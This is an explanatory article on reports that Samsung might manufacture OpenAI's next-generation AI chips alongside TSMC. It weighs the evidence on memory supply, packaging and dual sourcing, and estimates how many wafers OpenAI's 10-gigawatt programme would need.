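# Why OpenAI might have its next AI chips made by both TSMC and Samsung

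## What OpenAI said in September 2026, and how its chips are made

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, designs its own chips for running AI models and pays foundries, companies that make chips designed by others, to manufacture them. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. Samsung Electronics of South Korea, one of the world's main makers of memory chips, also has a foundry division. In September 2026, a remark by an OpenAI manager in Seoul led part of the technology press to conclude that Samsung would make OpenAI's next chips alongside TSMC, but OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement.

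### The remark and the clarification

Harrison Kim, general manager of OpenAI Korea, spoke on 9 September at a press conference for the Korean office's first anniversary. *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, a Reuters report by Yang, quotes him as listing "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" among the areas where the two companies had made the most progress. He did not elaborate, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers. The next day, OpenAI Korea said in a statement that Kim had meant the existing relationship, including Samsung's use of ChatGPT and an October 2025 letter of intent for Samsung to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres. The company added, "We have nothing new to announce on this front."

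That statement is not a denial, because OpenAI did not withdraw the words "joint production" or say that Samsung would make no processors. Perhaps Kim was loosely describing the supply of memory, or perhaps Kim spoke too early about a project that OpenAI was not ready to discuss. OpenAI could have issued the same statement in either case, and a foundry would normally reply as Samsung did whether or not it had the order. Kim was no more specific elsewhere in the press conference. A Korean transcript of the questions, 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*, includes one about what the spread of AI would mean for South Korea's chip industry. Kim answered, without mentioning a foundry, that demand would continue and that OpenAI was working hard to secure what it needed from the supply chain, which made Korean companies important to it.

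Several outlets had already gone further by then. On the day of the press conference, Shaik (2026) presented the remark as fact in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, published on the Samsung news site SamMobile. The News International's *OpenAI deepens Samsung partnership to co-develop AI chips* (2026) described OpenAI as a Samsung customer that was becoming a co-designer, and reported that the company had "confirmed" closer ties in chip manufacturing. TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* stayed closer to what Kim had said. After the clarification, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Deepens Samsung Partnership Around Next-Gen AI Chips* (2026) contrasted SamMobile's claim with it and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed Samsung as the maker of its next processor. All of this coverage relies on one sentence from Kim, so the number of articles adds nothing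 to the evidence.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* gives the fullest version of the inference about a second foundry. Its writer, Anton Shilov, understood Kim to have revealed a plan for Samsung's foundry to make at least some of OpenAI's processors. If that was accurate, Shilov reasoned, OpenAI would be buying from both TSMC and Samsung, which suggested that it needed enormous volumes. Shilov acknowledged that OpenAI had not explained whether Samsung would be a second source for Jalapeño or make a different processor.

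The article's headline uses the term "double-sourcing", more often called dual sourcing, which means that two foundries make the same chip at the same time. If TSMC kept making Jalapeño while Samsung made a later processor, OpenAI would be using two foundries but would still have a single source for each chip. A fire or an earthquake at one foundry would then completely stop production of one chip, whereas with dual sourcing the other foundry would keep making it. But dual sourcing requires the customer to fit one design to two factories. Kim's words are compatible with either arrangement, and also with Samsung supplying only the memory that goes beside the processor.

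Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Richard Ho, who leads its hardware work, visited South Korea on 30 and 31 October and met executives of Samsung and of SK, the group that includes the memory maker SK Hynix. 박 (2026) supposed in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* that the talks with SK had covered memory and data centres. Because Ho was there, chips probably came up at some point on the trip. But *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the Samsung meeting as a seminar where about 50 executives from the group's technology, finance and biotechnology units discussed how AI could change the way they run their businesses.

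### Jalapeño

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026 with Broadcom, an American chip company that helps other firms turn their designs into products. The chip is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. OpenAI still creates, or trains, its models on other hardware, mostly Nvidia's. Engineers call a chip like Jalapeño an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) because it serves one kind of work. OpenAI does not plan to sell it. Ho told the news site Axios, in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, that the company needed so many of the chips itself that it could not imagine when it would have any to spare.

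The first measurements partly explain that appetite. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that on three openly available models the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, at peak throughput, as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, checked runs in OpenAI's laboratory but cautioned that OpenAI had supplied all the numbers. They also thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, were a fairer comparison. They found Jalapeño ahead of Rubin in output per megawatt and about level in output per dollar. In their judgement, output per megawatt matters more because OpenAI is shorter of electricity for its data centres than of money or floor space.

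Jalapeño is close to the largest chip that anyone can make in one piece. A foundry prints many copies of a circuit onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. In Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026), Shilov estimated from photographs that the main die measures 25.46 by 33 millimetres, or about 840 square millimetres. Current lithography machines can print at most 858 square millimetres in a single exposure, a ceiling known as the reticle limit.

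Die size affects yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for only about sixty dies of 840 square millimetres. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and discarding it wastes more silicon. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's chip has "yield harvesting" for its cores, the repeated units that do the computing, and for its channels. This technique generally lets a company switch off a faulty unit and use the rest of the die. Yield on a chip like this therefore depends partly on the design and partly on how clean and well controlled the foundry's process is.

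The process is TSMC's "3nm" generation. A process node is one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology, and the number in its name is a label that need not match the size of anything on the chip. Labels from different foundries are not directly comparable either, so Samsung's 2nm is not necessarily one step finer than TSMC's 3nm. TSMC offers its 3nm generation in several variants. Jalapeño's main die uses N3P, while a smaller companion die, which handles external communication, uses N3E.

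Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the main die. Each is a pile of memory chips, placed close to the processor so that data has only a short way to travel. The stacks use HBM4, the same generation as in Rubin, and together they hold 216 gigabytes (36 per stack) and deliver 15.4 terabytes a second. When a model writes an answer word by word, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again, which often limits how fast it can answer. OpenAI designed the chip with this limit in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a report from the conference where OpenAI presented the design, describes 64 slices of processor cores, each paired with its own slice of memory. The whole component is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 and 1,400 for the Nvidia chips in OpenAI's comparison.

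### Nine months or sixteen

Two published figures for how long Jalapeño took to develop differ because they count from different starting points. Both end at tape-out, when the designers hand the finished physical design to the foundry for production. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave nine months from initial design, which it believed was the fastest such cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues put the figure at about sixteen months.

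Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reproduces the timeline OpenAI showed at the conference: an architectural concept in late 2024, an RTL freeze during 2025 and tape-out late that year. RTL (register-transfer level) is the code that specifies what a chip's circuits do in each clock cycle. The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, so they began in about February 2025, some months after the concept and more than half a year after the first hires.

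So the nine months leave out the recruiting, the early architectural work and everything after tape-out. The foundry still had to make the first chips, and OpenAI had to test them, correct them and prepare them for service. If the first racks go into use at the end of 2026, as OpenAI plans, that will be about thirteen months after tape-out and about two and a half years after hiring began. Shilov says designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. Jalapeño was quick by that standard even if the count runs from the start of hiring to tape-out, though by less than the nine-month figure implies.

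The chips that OpenAI had tested were the first version, labelled A0. By August, TSMC was already making a second version, B0, which Shan and colleagues expected to do about 25 percent more work per watt. Revisions like this are routine, and each has to go through the foundry again.

### The schedule and the next two generations

OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues say production will rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of that year. The next milestone they mention is 100 megawatts of installed hardware. They say a rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary computers that controls it together use roughly 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, not counting cooling.

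OpenAI is developing two successors to Jalapeño. In August it described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape", but named no foundry for either. Its engineers said at the conference that the second is meant to improve performance per watt, and the third to provide economical service with very low delay. These are presumably the "next-generation chips" Kim meant. If Samsung helps make OpenAI's processors, it is more likely to start with one of these than with Jalapeño, which TSMC is already producing.

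### One chip, from architecture to server rack

The work starts at OpenAI, where engineers decide how many cores the chip has, how those cores reach memory and which number formats they use, based on the models the company expects to run. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) credits OpenAI with the core design and Broadcom with specific knowledge that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI also used its own models at this stage, and says they helped shrink the area of the chip's matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10 percent.

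Broadcom, as the design partner, then turns the architecture into something a foundry can manufacture and deals with the foundry on the customer's behalf. The RTL describes what the circuits should do but not where they go, so engineers have to place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. They need the foundry's process design kit, a set of files with the layout rules and transistor models for one particular node. Because a layout that follows TSMC's kit for N3P does not meet the rules of a Samsung node, the customer and design partner have to choose a foundry well before tape-out. The second generation was deep in development by August, so OpenAI and Broadcom had probably chosen its node before Kim spoke.

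Most of this work costs the same whether OpenAI later orders a thousand chips or a million. Engineers call the one-off design cost, which a company spends before it has its first saleable chip, non-recurring engineering (NRE). Broadcom can reduce this cost somewhat because it reuses blocks of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Shilov saw this reuse as another reason for Jalapeño's quick development.

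After tape-out, TSMC prints the design onto wafers. The HBM comes from another supplier, and only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. OpenAI has not said whose memory Jalapeño uses, but Shan and colleagues think it is probably Samsung's. If they are right, Samsung already makes an expensive and essential part of OpenAI's chip, and Kim could have spoken of joint production without having a foundry order in mind. The division between memory makers and foundries has also become less clear, because a foundry can make the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack that manages traffic between the stack and the processor.

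Advanced packaging joins the separate dies and the HBM into one component. TSMC's main method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets the dies side by side on a thin layer that carries thousands of fine connections between them, and mounts the assembly on a base that plugs into a circuit board. TSMC does this packaging for Jalapeño and also makes the wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's September article. The package holds the main die, the communication die, the six memory stacks and two blank pieces of silicon that only support the structure. The November 2025 tape-out covered this whole assembly, not just the main die, so the design that OpenAI and Broadcom handed over was specific to TSMC's packaging as well as its transistors.

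Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer that worked with OpenAI on the boards and racks, is then to build the hardware around the chip. Each tray holds eight Jalapeño chips, and sixteen trays make up a rack of 128. Broadcom also supplies the Tomahawk switches that connect the chips within a rack and link sixteen racks into a single system of 2,048 chips. The racks then go to data centres run by Microsoft and other partners. A rack could take a processor from either foundry if the finished packages matched in size, connections, power draw and speed.

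## What Samsung's part could be

Harrison Kim's phrase "joint production" could describe at least four arrangements, which differ in how much of an OpenAI chip Samsung would make. They range from Samsung selling OpenAI only memory to Samsung's foundry making the same processor as TSMC, which is the only arrangement that would be dual sourcing.

| Arrangement | What Samsung makes | Who makes the main processor die | Dual sourcing? |
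|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | HBM and other memory | TSMC | No |
| Parts around the processor | Memory, plus base dies, a companion die or packaging | TSMC | No |
| A later processor | The processor die of one future chip | Samsung for that chip, TSMC for Jalapeño | No |
| The same processor | Some copies of a chip that TSMC also makes | Both | Yes |

Samsung could make a chip's processor and also supply its memory, so proof that it supplies memory does not count against a foundry order. But the more of Kim's sentence that memory supply can explain, the weaker the sentence is as evidence of a foundry order.

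### Memory

Memory is the best-documented part of the relationship. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to expand their output of advanced memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. DRAM is the working memory of nearly every computer, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM. Samsung's own announcement, which Design & Reuse's *Samsung and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership* (2025) reproduces, instead gives the figure as OpenAI's projected demand of up to 900,000 wafers a month, which Samsung would help to meet.

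The figure covers two suppliers together, and it is either a production target or a forecast of demand, not an order. Samsung signed a letter of intent, which sets out what the parties plan to do but usually does not bind them. Neither announcement gives a price, a delivery date or Samsung's share. Samsung called itself a "strategic memory partner", and OpenAI did not mention manufacturing processors. OpenAI Korea pointed to this letter when it clarified Kim's remark, and that makes the memory-only explanation more likely.

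In March 2026 the Korea Economic Daily reported a more specific plan, which *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (Yang, 2026) summarizes. Unnamed industry sources expected Samsung to supply up to 800 million gigabits of twelve-layer HBM4 in the second half of the year for OpenAI's first processor, which TSMC would make. Samsung declined to comment. When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño three months later, the manufacturer was TSMC, the memory was HBM4, and each stack held 36 gigabytes, the total capacity of twelve layers of 24-gigabit chips. Because these details matched the report, the sources evidently knew something about the project, which makes their naming of Samsung more credible. *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026), by the research firm TrendForce, cites another Korean outlet, Aju News, which also named Samsung as the supplier.

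The quantity is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's schedule. A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so 800 million gigabits would fill about 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 460,000 Jalapeño chips at six stacks each. At the rack power that Shan and colleagues give, those chips would draw nearly 600 megawatts, but OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. Perhaps OpenAI meant to buy well ahead of need, or the schedule slipped after March. The "up to" figure may also have been a ceiling that nobody expected to reach.

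Even 800 million gigabits is a small fraction of the memory in the letter of intent. With twelve memory dies in each stack, Samsung would need about 33 million dies. If a wafer yields 300 to 500 usable dies (a rough assumption), that is 11,000 to 19,000 wafers a month for half a year, or 1 to 2 percent of the 900,000 in the letter. Most of the memory in the letter would therefore go into other machines in OpenAI's data centres. However, Kim spoke of "the next-generation chips we are developing", which fits the HBM4 for OpenAI's own processors better than the letter as a whole.

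Other things Kim said at the press conference also suggest that Samsung's part is memory. Kim counted the chip work among the areas where the two companies had "gained the most recognition". That description fits a memory partnership that the companies had publicised after a meeting at South Korea's presidential office better than a foundry project that nobody had announced. By Yang's account, Kim was also talking about memory chips when describing rising demand and the importance of Korean suppliers.

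Supplying memory alone would not explain Kim's wording well. A company that buys a component does not normally claim to produce it jointly with the seller, let alone to be researching it. But if Kim made the remark in Korean, the English is a translation, and its exact wording is weak evidence.

### Base dies, companion dies and packaging

Samsung's foundry can make part of OpenAI's chip even if OpenAI doesn't order a processor from it. It uses a 4nm process to make the logic dies at the base of Samsung's HBM4 memory stacks. (SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC.) If Samsung supplies all of Jalapeño's memory, every finished chip contains six logic dies from Samsung's foundry, so "production" is an accurate description of Samsung's role.

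Samsung's standard base die requires little joint research with customers, because Samsung designs it and can sell the same one to every HBM4 customer. But memory makers are also preparing custom base dies for later generations of HBM. These let a customer move some of its own circuitry, such as the controller that manages memory traffic, from the processor to the bottom of the stack. The processor's designers, the memory maker and the foundry would have to develop such a die together.

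Samsung already discusses memory and foundry work together. *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* (Yang, July 2026) reports on a conversation between Jun Young-hyun, who heads Samsung's chip division, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jun described the subject as next-generation foundry cooperation, and it included two future generations of memory, HBM4E and HBM5. Samsung's talks with OpenAI could also be partly about memory. OpenAI and Samsung might be working on a custom base die. This is a guess, but it would account for both "production" and "research" without a processor order.

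The October 2025 announcement offers some support for the idea that Samsung's part could be packaging. In it, Samsung listed logic and foundry among its technologies, and added that its abilities in packaging and in "heterogeneous integration between memory and system semiconductors" would let it provide "unique solutions for OpenAI". Heterogeneous integration here means joining memory and processor dies in one component. Samsung's statement is promotional and doesn't commit it to anything, but the companies also said they would develop future technologies together, which is close to Kim's "research". Packaging is also the only skill besides memory that Samsung tied specifically to OpenAI.

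TSMC packages Jalapeño, but Samsung could package a successor around a processor die from TSMC. TSMC would then have to ship its wafers to a competitor. Samsung could also make a companion die like the one that handles Jalapeño's external communication. OpenAI could use this small die to try out a new foundry without making the whole chip depend on the result. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI plans this, but in July Samsung agreed to make communications chips for OpenAI's design partner.

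### The Broadcom memorandum

Broadcom deals with the foundry on OpenAI's behalf, so an agreement between Broadcom and Samsung could bring OpenAI's chips to Samsung even if it didn't mention OpenAI. Broadcom and Samsung announced a memorandum of understanding on 25 July 2026. Samsung (2026) estimated that their collaboration across memory and foundry would be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. The memorandum, like a letter of intent, is not a binding order.

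Journalists gave conflicting accounts of the memorandum. Bloomberg's *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Hooyeon Kim, 2026) called it a contract. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* described the 2nm manufacturing and the packaging as work on Broadcom's AI accelerators, which are processors like Jalapeño. Yang, writing for Reuters, took the foundry part to be about communications chips.

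Samsung's own text mostly supports Yang. It mentions AI accelerators only in the part on memory, where Samsung is to supply HBM and other products for Broadcom's next generation of them. The foundry part covers processes of 2nm and below for "Broadcom's products, including Wireless Broadband Communications (WBC) solutions", a name that suggests Wi-Fi and similar chips. Because of the word "including", the products could also include accelerators. But if Samsung had just won an order to make AI processors, it would have had every reason to name them, because those are the orders its foundry most needs to show investors.

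The part on packaging better supports the idea of a Samsung-made AI processor. The companies expect to extend their work to 2.3D and 2.5D packaging "built on Samsung's 2nm process", for AI and networking silicon. TSMC's CoWoS is a 2.5D method that usually uses a connecting layer of silicon, while 2.3D generally uses an organic layer. If the main die in such a package came from Samsung's 2nm lines, Samsung would be making an AI chip for Broadcom. But this is only an expectation, and the companies named no customer or product.

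The $200 billion is a poor guide to foundry orders, because Samsung did not divide it between memory and foundry. It is about twelve times the $16.5 billion contract that Tesla gave Samsung's foundry in 2025, so most of it is presumably for memory. Some of that memory could go beside OpenAI's next processors, since Broadcom helps develop them. The memorandum is therefore better evidence that Samsung will supply memory than that it will make parts of the processors, and only weak evidence that it will make a whole one.

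Samsung had signed a similar agreement with AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, in March. According to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026), it focused on HBM4 memory for a particular AMD accelerator, and the companies agreed only to discuss opportunities for foundry work. Samsung seems to use its memory, which AI companies badly need, to start conversations about its foundry. OpenAI may well be having such a conversation, and Kim could have overstated it.

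The Broadcom memorandum could still matter to OpenAI indirectly. Broadcom's engineers have to learn the rules in Samsung's process design kit and adapt some of their reusable circuit blocks to make any 2nm chip there. That work could reduce the one-off cost of making a later OpenAI chip at Samsung. The dates fit OpenAI's third generation better than its second, which was already deep in development a few weeks after the signing. However, Broadcom and Samsung may have started work before they signed.

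### A later processor made by Samsung

Reports that Samsung might make chips for OpenAI predate Jalapeño, and Farooqui (2026), writing for SamMobile, traces the first ones to 2024. OpenAI then chose TSMC. Shaik (2025), in *OpenAI reportedly chooses TSMC, not Samsung, to make its AI chips*, summarised a February 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI was finishing its first design and could send it to TSMC within months, to be made on the 3nm process. Shaik added that Samsung's foundry had a poor reputation because chips it made for Nvidia, Qualcomm and Samsung's own Exynos line had overheated and used too much power. Nvidia and Qualcomm had since moved to TSMC.

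That explanation is Shaik's, not OpenAI's, but the choice itself is evidence against Samsung, because OpenAI could have used either foundry and took the one with the better record. The choice is weaker evidence about later generations, for which OpenAI would be comparing newer processes at both companies.

OpenAI and Samsung apparently went on to work on a different processor. In late May 2026, Farooqui relayed a Korean report that Samsung had been developing an inference chip for OpenAI using the architecture of Arm, the British company whose designs run most smartphones. According to the report, the preliminary work had gone well, but the project had since slowed because of unexplained strategic differences. DIGITIMES's *Samsung Foundry eyes Anthropic as OpenAI chip project reportedly stalls* also says the work slowed. 勃潺 (2026), in *三星与OpenAI芯片合作突遭搁置 战略分歧致谈判暂停*, wrote that the talks had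 stopped indefinitely but that the two companies had not given up the plan. These articles probably retell a single report. 勃潺's article draws on several other websites and says that Anthropic invested in Samsung, when it was Samsung that invested in Anthropic.

The project may have resumed by September. The day before Kim's remark, Channel Insider's *Samsung, Arm Team Up on 2nm AI Chip* (2026) reported that Samsung and Arm were developing an AI chip for phones and other devices. Arm would provide the accelerator architecture, Samsung's chip-design division (System LSI) would design the rest, and Samsung's foundry would make the chip. Arm had reportedly approved the initial one-off design costs in late August. OpenAI was a possible customer, though none of the three companies had confirmed it.

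If this is the project that cooled in May, it fits Kim's sentence closely, because OpenAI and Samsung would develop a chip together and Samsung would then produce it. The only reason to link the two projects is that both involve Samsung, Arm and possibly OpenAI. A phone chip also would not add processors to OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI plans to develop several generations of those processors with Broadcom, whereas Samsung would be the design partner in the Arm project.

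Wccftech's *OpenAI’s “Sweetpea” Earbuds To Use Samsung’s 2nm Exynos Chip* passed on a rumour that OpenAI's planned earbuds would process some data on a Samsung chip and leave most of the work to the cloud. This rumour has the same limitation, because Exynos chips are Samsung's own products and OpenAI would be buying a finished chip, not designing one.

The best evidence that Samsung's part could be a data-centre processor comes from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cites three people with direct knowledge of the project, who said Anthropic had begun early work on its own chip and had talked to Samsung about making it. TrendForce adds that Anthropic was looking at Samsung's 2nm process and packaging, but had not yet reached detailed design, testing or manufacturing.

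Samsung also owns a stake in Anthropic. It took part in a $65 billion funding round in May with SK Hynix and Micron, and Anthropic stressed the three companies' importance to the world's supply of memory, storage and logic chips. Of the three, only Samsung has a foundry for advanced logic, so "logic" presumably refers to it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* predicted that the investment would help lead to a deal on chip design or manufacturing.

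SamMobile (2026) relayed Korean reports from June that System LSI had stopped work on a custom chip for Meta, at Meta's request and for unclear reasons. AI developers are evidently willing to talk to Samsung, but talks and early design work can end without an order. Anthropic's interest makes it more believable that OpenAI would give Samsung one of its later processors, but it is not evidence for dual sourcing, because Anthropic has no chip of its own in production at TSMC that Samsung could also make.

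### The same processor from two foundries

Dual sourcing has the least direct evidence. Kim used the word "joint" to describe work that OpenAI does with Samsung, not work that Samsung shares with TSMC. Tom's Hardware raised the possibility of dual sourcing based only on Kim's remark. The memorandum with Broadcom contains nothing about making one product at two foundries, and the Arm project was a separate design. On the day of the remark, TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet MS Today, cautioned that it was too early to conclude even that Samsung had won an order, since nobody had disclosed the manufacturer, the process or the volume.

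It is also unclear how much Samsung could make. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry running out of capacity*, saw the remark mainly as a sign of where Samsung's advanced wafers were going. Channel Insider, however, cited a report that Samsung's foundry was using about 70 to 80 percent of its capacity. Both can be right if that figure includes older processes, because the 2nm lines could be nearly full while others stood idle.

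The case for dual sourcing therefore depends on whether the benefits to OpenAI would justify the expense. Tesla evidently thought the benefits were worth it when it chose both TSMC and Samsung to make its AI5 chip.

### What would settle the question

The most useful fact would be the foundry and process node of OpenAI's second chip. If OpenAI or Broadcom named a Samsung process, Samsung's role would go beyond supplying memory and parts. Proving dual sourcing would also require evidence that TSMC was making the same chip. OpenAI could confirm this, or analysts could take apart two samples and find that the transistors differed, since each foundry's process has features that a laboratory can recognise under an electron microscope. If OpenAI named only TSMC, Samsung might still make the third generation.

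Outsiders would need to know who made each piece in the package to tell whether Samsung's part was memory or something else. OpenAI gave much of this detail about Jalapeño at the August conference, and a similar presentation on its successor could show whether Samsung made a custom base die or a companion die, or did the packaging.

Financial disclosures might come sooner. If Samsung disclosed how the $200 billion was split between memory and foundry, it would be easier to judge whether the Broadcom agreement was large enough to include large AI processors. A binding contract would be stronger evidence than the memorandum. The first sign might not name OpenAI. When Samsung disclosed its Tesla contract in a 2025 stock exchange filing, it didn't name the customer, and the public learned who it was from Elon Musk.

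## The argument from volume: OpenAI needs more chips than TSMC can supply

If both TSMC and Samsung made its processors, OpenAI would have to pay for engineering work at each company. It would have less reason to do that if TSMC could make all the chips OpenAI wanted. Tom's Hardware therefore took the apparent use of two foundries as a hint of "massive volume requirements". The argument also relies on the fact that TSMC cannot currently make as many advanced chips as its customers want.

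Even proof that Samsung was making processors for OpenAI would not show that the volumes were massive. If TSMC has no spare capacity, OpenAI might turn to Samsung for even a modest order. The order would have to be enormous only if TSMC had plenty of spare capacity.

### The shortage at TSMC

Six days after Harrison Kim's remark in Seoul, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply. Jalapeño needs 3nm wafers and CoWoS packaging, and one of its successors may well use 2nm.

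TSMC said much the same when it presented its quarterly results on 15 October. According to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), the company checks customers' requests against the cloud companies' spending and finances, the progress of their data centres, and whether those will have electricity. Demand still exceeded supply after these checks, and TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

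*台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), another account of the same call, is less definite about the future. It reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said the gap between supply and demand was still large but could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. TSMC was adding capacity while customers were raising their requests. Wei may have been talking about the years after 2027. In both accounts, TSMC did not promise customers any relief in the coming year.

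TSMC had a reason to sound confident that day, because shares in Asian chip companies were falling on doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for data centres. But it also kept its plan to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, which it probably would have cut if it privately expected demand to fade.

### New factories, and who gets their output

TSMC is expanding quickly, so the argument from volume is weaker for OpenAI's later chips. In 张's Chinese transcript of the call, *台积电法说会*, Wei says TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3nm. A new 3nm factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, and TSMC has now decided to build another there for the first half of 2028. It is also converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to 3nm work and adding 3nm factories in Arizona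 and Japan.

TSMC expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027. It plans to build thirteen plants in Taiwan for advanced processes and packaging over the next few years. Wei told analysts that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and Samsung's foundry is one of the few that could take that business.

OpenAI's second-generation chip will not need wafers in volume for some time. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from August that the chip could reach tape-out within months. At Jalapeño's planned pace of about thirteen months from tape-out to first racks, the second generation would enter service around the beginning of 2028, and most of its wafers would be made after that. Around the beginning of 2028, one of the new Tainan factories should already be running and the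 other about to start.

However, the new factories may not have much free capacity, because TSMC plans them with its customers years in advance and much of the output may already have a buyer. Chen's supply-chain sources said Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. But they also said Annapurna, the chip-design unit of Amazon's cloud business AWS, had recently obtained more 3nm capacity as AWS taped out more AI chips. A cloud company with its own processor can evidently get more capacity despite Nvidia and Apple's dominance.

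### How many wafers 10 gigawatts would take

OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom is the best guide to how many chips OpenAI wants. OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that the two companies would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators. Broadcom was to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. AI companies often measure such projects in units of power because a data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run.

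Ten gigawatts is a target. Verdict reports that the companies signed a term sheet, which outlines a deal but usually does not oblige either side to complete it. The full target is still the right number for testing the argument, because a smaller programme would need fewer wafers, so OpenAI would have less reason to look for a second foundry.

One gigawatt would run about 800,000 chips, and ten gigawatts about 8 million. Shan and colleagues estimate that a 128-chip rack and its control rack use 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses 700 watts of that at its rated power, and the rest goes to the ordinary computers, switches and other equipment around it.

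This leaves out cooling, which would reduce the number of chips if the 10 gigawatts has to cover it. But in OpenAI's tests, the chip's sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts. If OpenAI could plan its data centres around that figure, the total would be 1.1 kilowatts per chip, and a gigawatt would run about 910,000 chips.

The next step is to find how many dies fit on a wafer. A common approximation for a round wafer of diameter d and a die of area S is:

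dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres, the terms are 82.4 and 22.8, which gives about 60 dies. For Jalapeño's slightly smaller main die, the formula gives 61.

Defects will make some of the 60 unusable. TSMC and OpenAI have not published the usable share for Jalapeño, so the calculation uses two assumed values, 40 and 70 percent. Forty percent would be poor for a process that TSMC has run for several years, especially since OpenAI's design allows some faulty units to be switched off. The true figure is probably closer to 70 percent or above it.

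Finally, the table assumes that TSMC makes the wafers at an even rate over 36 months, from about the middle of 2026 to the middle of 2029. Production would end before the programme does in late 2029 because TSMC has to finish a wafer some months before its chips can go into a working rack.

| | 40 percent usable | 70 percent usable |
|---|---|---|
| Usable dies per wafer | 24 | 42 |
| Wafers per gigawatt (800,000 chips) | 33,000 | 19,000 |
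| Wafers for 10 gigawatts (8 million chips) | 333,000 | 190,000 |
| Wafers a month over 36 months | 9,300 | 5,300 |
| Share of TSMC's 3nm capacity in mid-2026 | 5 to 6 percent | 3 percent |

The capacity in the last row comes from TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). Its supply-chain sources put TSMC's 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still too little to meet demand. TSMC does not confirm such numbers, but even if the sources overstated its capacity by half, OpenAI's share would stay below 10 percent.

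OpenAI won't take its wafers at an even pace, because production starts slowly. If it installed half of the 10 gigawatts in a single year, it would need about 8,000 to 14,000 wafers a month that year, or 5 to 9 percent of TSMC's mid-2026 capacity. The busiest year would probably be 2028 or 2029, when TSMC will have more 3nm capacity than it has now.

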